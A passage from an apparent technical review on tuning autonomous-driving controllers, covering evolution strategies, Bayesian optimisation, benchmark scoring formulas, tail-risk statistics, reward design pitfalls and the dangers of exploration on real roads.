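Full CMA-ES also accumulates the directions of successive moves, and Pourchot and Sigaud add a little extra variance to keep the search from converging too early.

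Suppose the lane keeper's mean gain is −0.4 and the learner tries −0.5, −0.45, −0.35 and −0.3. The two strongest gains, −0.5 and −0.45, score best, so with equal weights the new mean is −0.475. Their spread is about 0.08 when measured from the old mean, but would be only 0.025 if measured from the new mean, as in the simpler cross-entropy method. That smaller spread would narrow the search while it was still making progress.

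The covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters. It has 32,131 distinct entries for a controller with 253 weights and more than two trillion for a planner with 2.3 million weights. Pourchot and Sigaud therefore keep only the diagonal for their networks, so their search can no longer follow ridges where several parameters must change together.

### Bayesian optimisation

When one trial takes minutes or hours, it can be worth spending more computation on choosing the next setting to try. Bayesian optimisation does this by fitting a statistical model to all the scores so far and using it to pick the next θ. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the method as best suited to problems with fewer than 20 parameters.

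The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings score similarly. A function k(θ, θ′) measures similarity and equals 1 for identical settings. Let y be the scores so far, measured from their average, K the similarities among the tested settings, k the similarities between those settings and a new θ, and ν² the variance of the noise in a score. In this notation, *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) gives the predicted score m and its uncertainty s as

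m(θ) = kᵀ (K + ν²I)⁻¹ y

s²(θ) = 1 − kᵀ (K + ν²I)⁻¹ k

The learner then tries the θ with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, f⁺. Apart from an optional margin, *Parameter Optimization using high-dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2020) writes it as

EI(θ) = (m − f⁺) Φ(Z) + s φ(Z), with Z = (m − f⁺) / s

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best gain so far scored 8. The model predicts 8.1 ± 0.3 for a gain of −0.52, close to that setting, and 7.5 ± 2 for a gain of −0.7, which nobody has tried. The expected improvements are 0.18 and 0.57, so the learner tries −0.7, although it expects a lower score there.

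Leaping to untried parameters lets Bayesian optimisation use few trials, but it would be alarming on a real car, so some versions add safety limits. Noisy scores cause another difficulty. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) recounts that Jones and colleagues introduced expected improvement in 1998 for scores without noise. In traffic, the best score so far, f⁺, may belong to a mediocre controller that met an easy junction. Frazier's tutorial includes a generalisation of expected improvement for noisy scores.

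### How the trial drives differ

With independent action noise of 0.1, two successive steering commands typically differ by 0.14 even if the car has hardly moved. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Performance-Driven Controller Tuning via Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* that this jitter wears out the hardware, and that it explores poorly because a heavy machine averages most of it away. If a controller gain is perturbed instead, the car steers a little harder towards the lane centre for the whole drive, and the learner observes the effect.

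When the learner perturbs parameters, some fixed controller can reproduce every behaviour it explores. If the gain −0.5 does well, the engineer can install that gain. With action noise, a random jerk to the left may carry the car past a bollard even though no value of θ would make the controller jerk left there and then steer normally at the same offset a moment later. Perturbing parameters also limits exploration to what the controller can express, so the one-gain lane keeper will never discover braking.

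Smooth driving can still be unsafe. If a perturbation makes a gain positive, the car steers smoothly off the road. With neural networks, it is also hard to predict how much a change in the weights will alter the driving. Salimans and colleagues found that, in some Atari games, randomly perturbed networks took the same action whatever was on the screen, until they changed how the network normalises its signals.

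Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, adjust the amount of noise according to its effect on the controller's actions. If the perturbed network's actions stay within a chosen distance of the unperturbed network's, the noise increases, and otherwise it decreases. They perturb the weights only to collect experience and still train with ordinary gradient methods. On two simulated tasks with rare rewards, swinging a pole upright and driving a car up a hill, DDPG learned with parameter noise but failed with every kind of action noise tested. On most tasks with frequent rewards, the type of noise made little difference, and they warn that parameter noise is not guaranteed to improve results.

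### Length, size and derivatives

The strongest argument for perturbing parameters is that the noise in the gradient estimate doesn't grow with the length of the drive. In the lane keeper's 20-second drive, the random terms in the policy gradient add up to a typical size of about 71. Drawing the gain once, with a spread of 0.2, varies the command just as much at an offset of 0.5 m, but it produces a single random term with a typical size of 5, however long the drive lasts. Salimans and colleagues derive the general result that the variance of the plain policy gradient grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, while the variance of an evolution strategy doesn't depend on the number of steps. Critics and discounting narrow the gap, but they can bias the estimate.

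Perturbing parameters can take more samples when the controller has many of them. Vemula and colleagues derive upper bounds on the number of samples needed to come within a tolerance e of a point where the slope is zero. The bound grows as d² / e³ for parameter perturbation and as p²H⁴ / e⁴ for action perturbation, where d is the number of parameters, p the number of action dimensions and H the number of steps. Doubling the number of parameters quadruples the first bound and leaves the second unchanged, while doubling the length of the drive multiplies the second by 16. These are worst-case bounds with unknown constants, so they can't be used to determine which method needs fewer samples for a given car. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of parameters, since feeding a model every input twice doubles its parameters without making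 the task harder.

A single score for the whole drive also doesn't show where the car lost points. Plappert and colleagues compared their gradient-trained networks with published evolution-strategy results on 21 Atari games, and their networks scored higher on 15 of them with a twenty-fifth of the data.

Neither policy gradients nor parameter perturbation needs a differentiable score, so a collision can subtract 100 points. But policy gradients require differentiating the controller's action probabilities with respect to its parameters θ, which rules out many conventional controllers with thresholds, rules or built-in optimisers. Parameter perturbation can be used with these controllers because it needs only the final score.

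### Tuning conventional controllers in 2022

This last benefit motivated Lei and colleagues to combine the two families. They redraw the parameters every 10 or 20 time steps (one or two seconds) instead of once per drive, and a critic estimates the advantage of each short segment. The update is the evolution-strategy formula with these advantages in place of whole-drive returns. One fixed controller could still reproduce each segment, but no longer a whole drive.

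They tested the method only in simulation, on two tasks. One was a cruise controller with four parameters. The other was a path tracker that repeatedly plans ahead with an internal model of the car. Its 19 parameters were six physical quantities, such as the car's mass, and 13 weights that balance goals such as accuracy and comfort. Over five runs of the path-tracking task, the new method reached an average cost of 41.7 (lower is better), compared with 51.3 for Bayesian optimisation and 185.0 for CMA-ES. A tracker that knew the true vehicle model and cost function scored 37.2. Tuning took about 1.8 hours with the new method and more than 7 hours with either of the other two.

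The competing methods' results varied widely between runs, by ± 22.9 for Bayesian optimisation and ± 184.6 for CMA-ES, and both were off-the-shelf versions with recommended settings. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how convenient the methods are to use than of the limits of either one. Lei and colleagues also found that an extra reward for getting the car's physics right made the internal model more accurate but barely improved the driving.

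### A tractor steered by 253 weights

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) compared several ways of finding the weights of one small steering network. A research tractor at the Technical University of Munich follows lines and arcs at 1 m/s, and its steering has a dead time of 0.45 seconds followed by a lag. The score is the average sideways error in centimetres plus 200 times the share of failed paths, so lower is better. A path fails when the error exceeds 2 m.

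One starting point was a network that PPO had trained for a tractor with faster steering. On the new tractor, that network failed on 352 of 512 test paths. The other starting point was a network with all its weights set to zero. Most methods got 25 evaluations, each a simulated run over the same 64 paths.

The gain grid multiplied the network's output by a single factor between 0.1 and 10. The (1+1) evolution strategy added noise to all 253 weights, with more noise on larger weights. Its step size grew by a factor of 1.5 after an improvement and shrank by the fourth root of 1.5 after a failure, so it holds steady when one proposal in five succeeds. Oksanen also asked two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, to write new weights directly as text. The models could not run code, but their prompt contained the tractor's equations, and after each proposal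 they received its scores and a recording of its worst moment.

| Method | Budget per run | Repair: score | Repair: failed paths | From zero: score | From zero: failed paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | none | 190.53 | 352 | 268.09 | 512 |
| Gain grid | 25 evaluations | 97.76 | 170 | 268.09 | 512 |
| (1+1) evolution strategy, median of 5 runs | 25 evaluations | 15.41 | 1–28 | 267.95 | 512 |
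| (1+1) evolution strategy, median of 5 runs | 1,000 evaluations | 10.00 | 1–9 | 257.88 | 512 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one session | 25 evaluations | 7.82 | 0 | 4.94 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, one session | 25 evaluations | 9.36 | 1 | 7.00 | 0 |
| PPO (best run for the repair, median of 98 from zero) | 20 million steps | 2.78 | 0 | 5.05 | 0–6 |

The gain grid failed because it scaled all the network's reactions by a common factor, and the repair had to change the balance between them. The evolution strategy failed when it started with all weights at zero. A signal from the path has to pass through four layers of weights, so the effect of a small random change is a product of four small numbers. The tractor barely steered, which left the strategy almost nothing to compare. PPO can't start from exact zeros either, so Oksanen first added a little noise to the weights.

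Each evaluation of the evolution strategy covers 64 paths of 60 m each, driven at 1 m/s with 20 steps a second, which comes to about 77,000 steps. The long runs of 1,000 evaluations therefore used up to 77 million steps, nearly four times the 20 million of a PPO run, and got a worse result. This fits the theory for 253 parameters, but the (1+1) strategy is the simplest evolution strategy, and CMA-ES might have done better.

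The language models' lead in the repair task is less secure than it looks from the medians. The best of the five evolution-strategy runs scored 9.37 after 25 evaluations, level with Claude Fable 5.1, and 5.07 after 1,000, ahead of both models. Oksanen also developed the prompt during the repair sessions. In the task that starts from zero, the difference is beyond doubt, but there the models used control theory instead of searching blindly.

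On 12 November 2026 the real tractor drove a 2.8 km path in a sloping field near Munich, with an operator in the cab who never had to intervene. Eight finished controllers steered it in turn: the four that the language models had written, three trained with PPO, and pure pursuit, the classical steering law that Elgouhary and El-Wakeel tuned. Oksanen did not test the gain-grid or evolution-strategy networks on the tractor, so they have only simulated scores. The best PPO network had a typical error of 12.6 cm, pure pursuit 18.5 cm, and the language models' controllers between 19.8 and 27.8 cm. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra's network from zero had beaten pure pursuit, with a score of 4.94 against 6.98. All eight controllers made their largest errors at the same places and drifted with the side slope, which was not in the simulator.

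## How is a candidate scored across many scenarios?

Every method described so far needs a number that rates a candidate controller's driving. Designers first combine progress, collisions, comfort and rule-breaking into a score for each drive, then combine those scores into an overall score for the controller. How they combine them at either step can change which candidate scores highest.

### Adding and multiplying the parts

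If a designer adds the parts of a score, enough progress can make up for a collision. If the designer multiplies them, a zero for collisions makes the whole score zero, however far the car got. The benchmark NAVSIM uses both operations in its PDM score, named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that rates its own candidate paths in the same way. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives the formula as

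PDMS = NC · DAC · (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely cover.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit another vehicle by keeping its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
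- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within fixed limits.

| Planned path | NC · DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with 80% of the possible progress | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Full progress, but harsh braking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Full progress, but too close to another car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
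| Standing still on an open road | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Hitting a cyclist | 0 | any | any | any | 0 |

Each path lasts four seconds, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The program applies the formula to each scene and then averages the results. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against first averaging each part of the formula across scenes, because failures tend to occur in the same scenes. If one scene is perfect and another has a collision, a failed TTC check and no progress, the average score is 0.5, but applying the formula to the averaged parts gives 0.29.

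The second version of NAVSIM extends the formula. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), it adds driving direction and traffic lights as multipliers, and lane keeping and another comfort measure to the weighted average. It also adds a filter that ignores a term in scenes where the recorded human failed it too. The benchmark's maintainers later corrected this filter, so *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after the correction separately.

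CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, scores whole routes. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, R, times a penalty factor P. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies P by a coefficient:

P = Π pⱼ^nⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and pⱼ is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that drives half the route without an infraction and then stops.

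This formula can reward stopping early. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once in every tenth of the route. It scores 7.2 if it stops after a fifth of the route and 0.6 if it finishes. Competitors noticed, and CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving. The new penalty, from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, is

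P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ nⱼ)

with cⱼ = 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.4 for a red light. The same car now scores 8.3 after a fifth of the route and 12.5 at the end. Stopping can still pay, though. A car with a clean record after 90% of the route keeps 90 points if it stops there, but gets only 50 if it finishes and hits a pedestrian on the way.

Multiplying penalties also makes the score depend heavily on route length. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) simulated a planner on routes with 90 dangerous situations, giving it an 84% chance of handling each one correctly. It averaged 14 infractions per route and a driving score of 0.6 out of 100. They used this estimate to question a rival planner's published score of 56.8.

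The choice of routes can greatly change a planner's score. In a comparison in *LEAD* (2025), the camera-based planners HiP-AD and SimLingo scored 86.8 and 85.1 on Bench2Drive, a set of short routes, but 7 and 22 on longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km.

### Mean and tail

Averaging over scenarios can hide crashes even when a crash scores zero. Suppose controllers A and B each drive 1,000 scenarios:

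| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Score when it doesn't crash | 90 | 92 |
| Crashes, each scoring 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean over all 1,000 scenarios | 89.91 | 91.54 |
| Mean over the worst 10 scenarios | 81 | 46 |

B has the higher mean score because its two extra points in each of 995 scenarios outweigh its four extra crashes. A does clearly better on the worst 1% of scenarios, where it has one crash and nine drives that scored 90, while B has five crashes and five drives that scored 92.

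The average over the worst fraction α of outcomes is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. With N scores sorted from worst to best, G₍₁₎ to G₍N₎, it is

CVaR_α = (1 / αN) · Σ G₍ᵢ₎, summed over the worst αN scores

A related measure, the value at risk, is the score at the edge of that tail. It would favour B, with 92 to A's 90, because it doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond the edge are.

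Which candidate scores higher depends on α. A scores higher when the tail covers from 0.2% up to about 18.5% of the scenarios, and B does when it is wider. If the tail is only the single worst scenario, they tie at zero. A designer could instead keep the mean and lower the score for a crash, but A would have the higher mean only if a crash scored below about −407.

Tail scores also use the data less efficiently. A 1% tail of 1,000 drives contains ten drives. A learner that trains only on this tail discards the other 990, so its updates are much noisier than updates based on the mean.

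### What 1,000 scenarios can establish

A's advantage in the tail is based on only six crashes. If both controllers were equally likely to crash, each of those crashes would be equally likely to be A's or B's, like a coin toss. Six tosses split 5 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, in 14 of 64 cases, or 22% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that A is safer. If 2,000 scenarios gave a split of 10 to 2, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

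A perfect record has limits too. If the true crash rate is p, the probability of 1,000 drives without a crash is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% at p = 0.3%, so zero crashes in 1,000 runs still allow a crash rate of about 0.3% at 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after N clean runs is about 3/N. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs, and the limit would only apply to scenarios like the ones in the test. (Proof from road miles runs into the same arithmetic.)

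Choosing among many candidates makes a crash-free record even less informative. If a learner tests 100 candidates that each crash in 0.3% of scenarios, about five of them will, by luck, finish 1,000 scenarios without a crash. The learner might keep one of these as its safest controller.

### Identical scenarios and fresh ones

Engineers can get more from the same number of drives by running both candidates through identical scenarios, with the same random seeds. A seed fixes the simulator's random choices, such as when a pedestrian steps out. The variance of the difference between two scores is

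Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

and a hard junction lowers both scores, which makes the covariance positive. Suppose each controller's score has a standard deviation of 15 points across scenarios. With separate sets of 1,000 scenarios, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.67 points. With identical scenarios and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.21 points. Separate sets would have to be ten times larger to match that.

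Pairing helps less when crashes are rare, because scenarios where both controllers crash, or neither does, don't show which one is safer. If A's only crash happened in a scenario where B also crashed, that leaves four scenarios, and only B crashed in each. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, 12.5% of the time, which is still too often to conclude that A is safer.

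The same seed doesn't always produce the same events. If one car arrives at a junction earlier, the simulator may use the next random number for a different pedestrian. Giving each road user its own stream of random numbers reduces this problem.

Shared test seeds also don't remove luck in training. Jaeger and colleagues trained Roach, an earlier PPO planner, five times with different seeds and tested each version three times. The average driving score was 22, with a standard deviation of 14 between training runs, so a single run could have made the method look much worse or much better than its average.

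Candidates can be compared on the same set of scenarios, but a learner that uses the set repeatedly will start to fit its peculiarities. The final test therefore needs scenarios that were not used in training or selection. Scenes recorded seconds apart on the same drive are nearly identical, so splitting the scenes at random isn't enough. *S2Planner* notes that the first version of NAVSIM has no standard validation set, and that researchers have to build one by keeping whole driving logs out of training.

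In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) tested how well their planner drives in a town missing from its training data. It scored 28.6 on CARLA's long validation routes when the training data included the town, and 13.4 when they left it out. Both figures are driving scores normalised for route length. Unfamiliarity with the town may not account for the whole drop, because the town made up almost 40% of the original data and they replaced it by repeating the remaining examples.

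They also altered individual scenes. When they moved a roadworks site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site blocked its own lane. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign, the planner failed to react. The standard scenarios contain too little variety to expose either mistake.

### Making rare dangers common

Ordinary driving rarely tests a controller's reactions to danger. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one scenario in 1,000, and the controller hits the pedestrian in 20% of those cases but never crashes otherwise. It crashes in 0.02% of scenarios, so a test of 1,000 ordinary scenarios would include no crashes 82% of the time.

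Importance sampling makes the dangerous cases more common in the test and then corrects for this in the average. If a scenario has probability p on the road and q in the test, its result gets the weight

w = p / q

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 test scenarios contain the pedestrian. The controller then crashes about 100 times. Each of those crashes has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.02%, which is correct. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 625,000 scenarios to be as precise.

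The weights are only as accurate as the road frequencies used to compute them. If pedestrians actually step out three times as often as the engineers assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. The method can also go wrong when there is a danger nobody thought to oversample. In this example, an ordinary scenario has a weight of about 2, so a single unexpected crash there would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimated rate, ten times the contribution of all 100 pedestrian crashes.

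Without the weights, the learner optimises as if every second van hid a pedestrian, and may learn to crawl past every van. Designers might want that caution, but the unweighted average no longer describes ordinary driving.

Popular benchmarks also oversample difficult scenes without reweighting the scores. *NAVSIM* reports that holding speed and heading constant scores 79% on the unfiltered recordings, where human drivers score 91%. *NAVSIM* removed scenes in which this strategy scored above 80%, and scenes in which the human scored below 80%, often because of labelling errors. On the remaining scenes, the strategy scored 22% and the humans 95%. The filtered set separates good planners from bad ones much better, but a score on it doesn't estimate how well a planner handles an average minute of driving.

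### Rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Benchmark scores rank finished controllers, while rewards determine what a controller is trained to achieve. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications, ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the return when a car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination, and when it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the drive that crashed a higher return.

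They then asked how much risk each reward accepts. Let p be the probability of a successful trip at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

A reward might give 1 point per kilometre and subtract 20 for a crash. On a 10 km trip, success returns 10, staying parked returns 0, and a crash halfway returns 5 − 20 = −15. The equation gives p = 0.6, which means one crash every 20 km. For this reward, the penalty always equals the number of kilometres per crash that the designer will tolerate, so a limit of one crash per 100,000 km requires a penalty of 100,000.

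Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 crashes. Even the strictest of the nine rewards gives a parked car a lower score than one that crashes 2,000 times as often as that driver. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and they say it shouldn't be judged by road standards.

Knox and colleagues also check for reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes. Thirteen of the 19 publications used it. Shaping can speed up learning, but it can also discourage the controller from moving over for an unsteady cyclist. Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes instead, and keeping any shaping separate from the true objective. They also warn against loopholes, missing or double-counted outcomes, incomplete descriptions of the problem, and adjusting the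 reward by trial and error until the results look right. All eight research teams that told them about their design process had adjusted rewards this way.

Researchers keep crash penalties low for a practical reason. A controller that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they see it as a reason to start from a competent controller or to raise the penalty gradually to its true value as driving improves. Jaeger and colleagues describe a reward from earlier work that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. Under that reward, standing still would have been the best policy in traffic that reacts to the car. The planner learned to drive only because it also imitated humans, and because replayed cars don't react and so run into a stationary one.

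*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) agrees that such checks are needed but argues that nobody can manually verify that a reward never encourages bad behaviour in something as complex as traffic. It calls for automatic validation, perhaps starting with programs that generate critical scenarios. However, comparing a crash with a parked car by hand takes only a few minutes, and most of the rewards failed that comparison.

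### A simpler reward and larger batches

The reward that Roach uses is typical of shaped driving rewards. At each step, it adds terms for speed, position and heading, each measured against a target that handwritten rules supply. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, use a reward of this kind, with the speed term

1 − |v − v*| / 6

where v is the car's speed and v* the target speed, both in metres per second. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car gets the full point at every step. Jaeger and colleagues found that planners trained with Roach's reward sometimes stayed put when the light turned green and waited for the next red.

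In CaRL, they replaced the shaped reward with one that mainly measures progress:

r = RC · Π p − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step. The factors p, between 0 and 1, reduce this percentage for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive and incurs a final deduction T of 1. A whole route is worth only 100 points, so the car can't accumulate reward by waiting.

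The two rewards responded in opposite ways when Jaeger and colleagues enlarged PPO's mini-batches, the portions of experience behind each gradient step:

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's shaped reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL's simple reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the shaped reward and large mini-batches, the planner stayed still on many routes, because a car that never moves never leaves its lane or points the wrong way. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger mini-batches average out the noise that would otherwise have pushed the learner out of this behavior, but they tested only one shaped reward.

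Large mini-batches let many simulators work in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues increased the number of samples from 10 million to 300 million and the mini-batch size from 1,024 to 16,384, and the driving score on longest6 v2 rose from 31 to 64. Training took a week on eight A100 processors. On the same benchmark, Roach scored 22 and PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with access to information about the upcoming scenarios, scored 73. Jaeger and colleagues also trained on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives. Simulations there always last 15 seconds, so they added a small bonus to their simple reward for every step without a major fault, to keep the car driving carefully after it had finished its route.

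CaRL's reward follows Knox and colleagues' advice to reward outcomes, but it fails their simplest check because it can score a crash above staying parked. Without discounting, a car that drives cleanly for half the route and then crashes gets 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small so that a planner early in training wouldn't learn to stay parked. The reward would therefore never favor staying parked, though a planner that could have finished the route still loses the points for the rest of it, because a crash ends the drive.

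PlanT 2.0, an imitation planner that learned by copying PDM-Lite, later passed CaRL on longest6 v2, scoring 74.7 in November 2025. It leads because it finishes more of each route, 98.8% against CaRL's 82%. It also hit pedestrians more often, with a reported rate of 0.03 against 0.01, so the ranking partly resembles the comparison between B and A. Those rates come from few collisions, so the threefold difference is uncertain.

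Some planners are still trained with shaped rewards. Lim and colleagues trained PlanRL with PPO and five added reward terms. They report driving scores 5% and 11% above earlier reinforcement-learning planners on two older CARLA benchmarks. PlanRL also passes its commands through a conventional path planner, so its results don't isolate the effect of the reward. The longest6 v2 benchmark remains much harder for planners that drive from camera images. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that the earlier imitation-trained models in its comparison failed every route, and that closed-loop reinforcement learning improved its own models on every measure.

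### A threshold that most paths already pass

A score can also decide which experiments deserve encouragement. Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreVLA*, trained a camera-based planner to imitate humans and to predict future images of the road. They then improved it with group-relative advantages, using the reward

R = PDMS + λ · b if PDMS > δ, and R = PDMS otherwise

The bonus b, between 0 and 1, measures how uncertain the model is about the images that would follow from a path, and λ sets the strength of the bonus. The model is more uncertain when the path is unfamiliar. In 1,000 straight-road scenes, changing the human's speed moved the path by 5.82 m on average but gave a bonus of only 0.04, while changing the direction moved it by 2.15 m and gave a bonus of 0.29. A path into a wall is also unfamiliar, so the threshold δ limits the bonus to paths that already score well.

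| Training | PDM score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 88.50 |
| PDM score as reward | 90.19 |
| With bonus, δ = 0 | 90.25 |
| With bonus, δ = 0.3 | 90.21 |
| With bonus, δ = 0.6 | 90.22 |
| With bonus, δ = 0.9 | 90.36 |

Sheng and colleagues say the three lower thresholds gave similar results because about 99% of the sampled paths already scored above 0.6. They say only the threshold of 0.9 began to separate safe new behaviour from risky behaviour. However, the best threshold beats the others by only 0.11 to 0.15 points, the table gives no spread between training runs, and they call the method insensitive to the exact threshold.

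The PDM formula also casts doubt on their explanation. A path that fails the time-to-collision check can score at most 7/12, or 0.58, so every path above 0.6 has passed that check, avoided collisions and stayed on the road. Raising the threshold to 0.9 therefore excludes paths because they are uncomfortable or make less than about 76% of the possible progress, not because they are dangerous by the benchmark's measures.

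The 99% figure doesn't apply to the test scenes either. After imitation learning, the planner failed the time-to-collision check in 4.3% of them, so it scored above 0.6 in at most 95.7%. The sampled paths presumably came from training scenes, which the planner had already learned to handle. In such scenes, most groups of paths include no dangerous ones, so the update mainly compares progress and comfort. To learn more about avoiding crashes, the planner would need scenes in which it still sometimes fails, like those the AXE team selected for the last hours of training.

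## Why is exploration dangerous on real roads?

A planner learns most about avoiding crashes in situations where it still sometimes crashes. In a simulator, those crashes cost computing time. On a public road they can kill people, and the case against exploring there consists of five claims:

1. A learner without prior knowledge discovers that an action is harmful only by taking it or by coming close.
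2. Nobody can reset a real crash and try again.
3. The other people on the road did not agree to take part in the trial.
4. Severe crashes are rare, so a good average return can hide them.
5. Each update weakens the safety evidence that engineers gathered for the previous controller.

*Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025) lists the safety and cost of large-scale exploration in real vehicles among the main barriers to reinforcement learning for camera-based driving. The two Toyota researchers instead trained their planner on a fixed set of simulated drives. The five claims aren't equally strong, though, and part of the argument doesn't apply to a learner that starts out competent.

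### Finding out that an action is harmful

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes exploration as dangerous because the learner takes actions whose consequences it doesn't understand well. Nothing in an untrained lane keeper favors a steering gain of −0.4 over one of +0.4. It has to try the positive gain, at least briefly, to learn that this gain steers the car off the road. It can learn from a near miss only if the reward registers near misses. If the reward deducts points only for contact, passing a cyclist with 10 cm to spare scores the same as passing with 1.5 m.

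Prior knowledge reduces the need for dangerous exploration. Amodei and colleagues point out that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book about them instead of a tiger. Similarly, a driving controller can learn from recordings of human driving and from simulators, so it doesn't need to begin with random steering on a road. But recordings of careful driving contain few crashes or skids, so the controller knows least about the actions that cause them.

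### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) made the second claim precise in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Proofs that exploration algorithms learn efficiently usually assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some controller can get from any state to any other, so every mistake can eventually be undone. A simulator with a reset button has this property. A helicopter that has crashed can't take off again, so the proofs no longer apply, and an algorithm that simply favours rarely visited states does nothing to avoid the crash.

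Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a way back. Let s₀ be a home state, T the moment when the engineer stops the experiment, and δ a chosen safety level such as 0.999. An exploring controller π₀ is δ-safe if there is a return controller πᵣ for which

P(the car gets back to s₀, if π₀ drives until T and πᵣ drives afterwards) ≥ δ

The probability covers both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about how the world works. Under this definition, safety is a property of a whole controller, not of a single state or action. For example, entering a narrow alley can be safe if the controller will back out, but not if it will keep going. The learner also has to know the way back. If the only exit is either left or right, the learner doesn't know which, and a wrong turn is fatal, then entering is unsafe even though a return route exists.

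Deciding whether any δ-safe controller exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm imposes a stricter condition that it can check quickly, and therefore explores less than it safely could. They tested it on simulated grids of up to 50 by 100 cells and on a Martian terrain problem, both far simpler than traffic.

On a road, the definition of the home state has to include the condition of everyone nearby, because a car could hit a cyclist and still drive home. The safety level δ also applies to each experiment separately. If each of 1,000 independent experiments just meets δ = 0.999, there is a 63% chance that at least one ends with no way to return to the home state.

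A car can recover from most exploratory actions, however. If it drifts 10 cm in an empty lane, it can steer back. Exploration is dangerous when an error grows into a collision before anyone corrects it, and how quickly that happens depends heavily on speed.

### How speed turns small noise into danger

Suppose exploration noise leaves a car pointing 3 degrees away from the direction of its lane. At speed v, it moves sideways in time t by

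d = v · t · sin 3°

The table assumes a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, which leaves 0.85 m on each side.

| Speed | Sideways movement in one second | Time to reach the lane line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.15 m | 5.8 s |
| 50 km/h | 0.73 m | 1.2 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 1.6 m | 0.5 s |

Sideways drift increases more steeply with speed when the error is in the steering angle than when it is in the heading, because a faster car also turns faster. If the front wheels stay off by a small angle φ, in radians, a car travelling at speed v drifts sideways by roughly v²φt² / (2ℓ) in time t, where ℓ is the distance between the axles. With ℓ = 2.8 m and an error of half a degree, the drift after one second is about 1 cm at 10 km/h and 1.4 m at 30 m/s (108 km/h), ignoring tyre slip. The energy in a crash also grows with the square of the speed, so it is about 117 times as high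 at 30 m/s as at 10 km/h.

The danger also depends on the kind of noise. A perturbed gain or slowly drifting noise can push the car the same way for seconds, unlike fresh noise at every step. Amodei and colleagues warn that exploration which follows a coherent plan for longer could do more harm than random single actions. Parameter perturbation is informative because it is consistent, but that consistency also gives a bad choice more time to cause a crash.

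### Risk without consent

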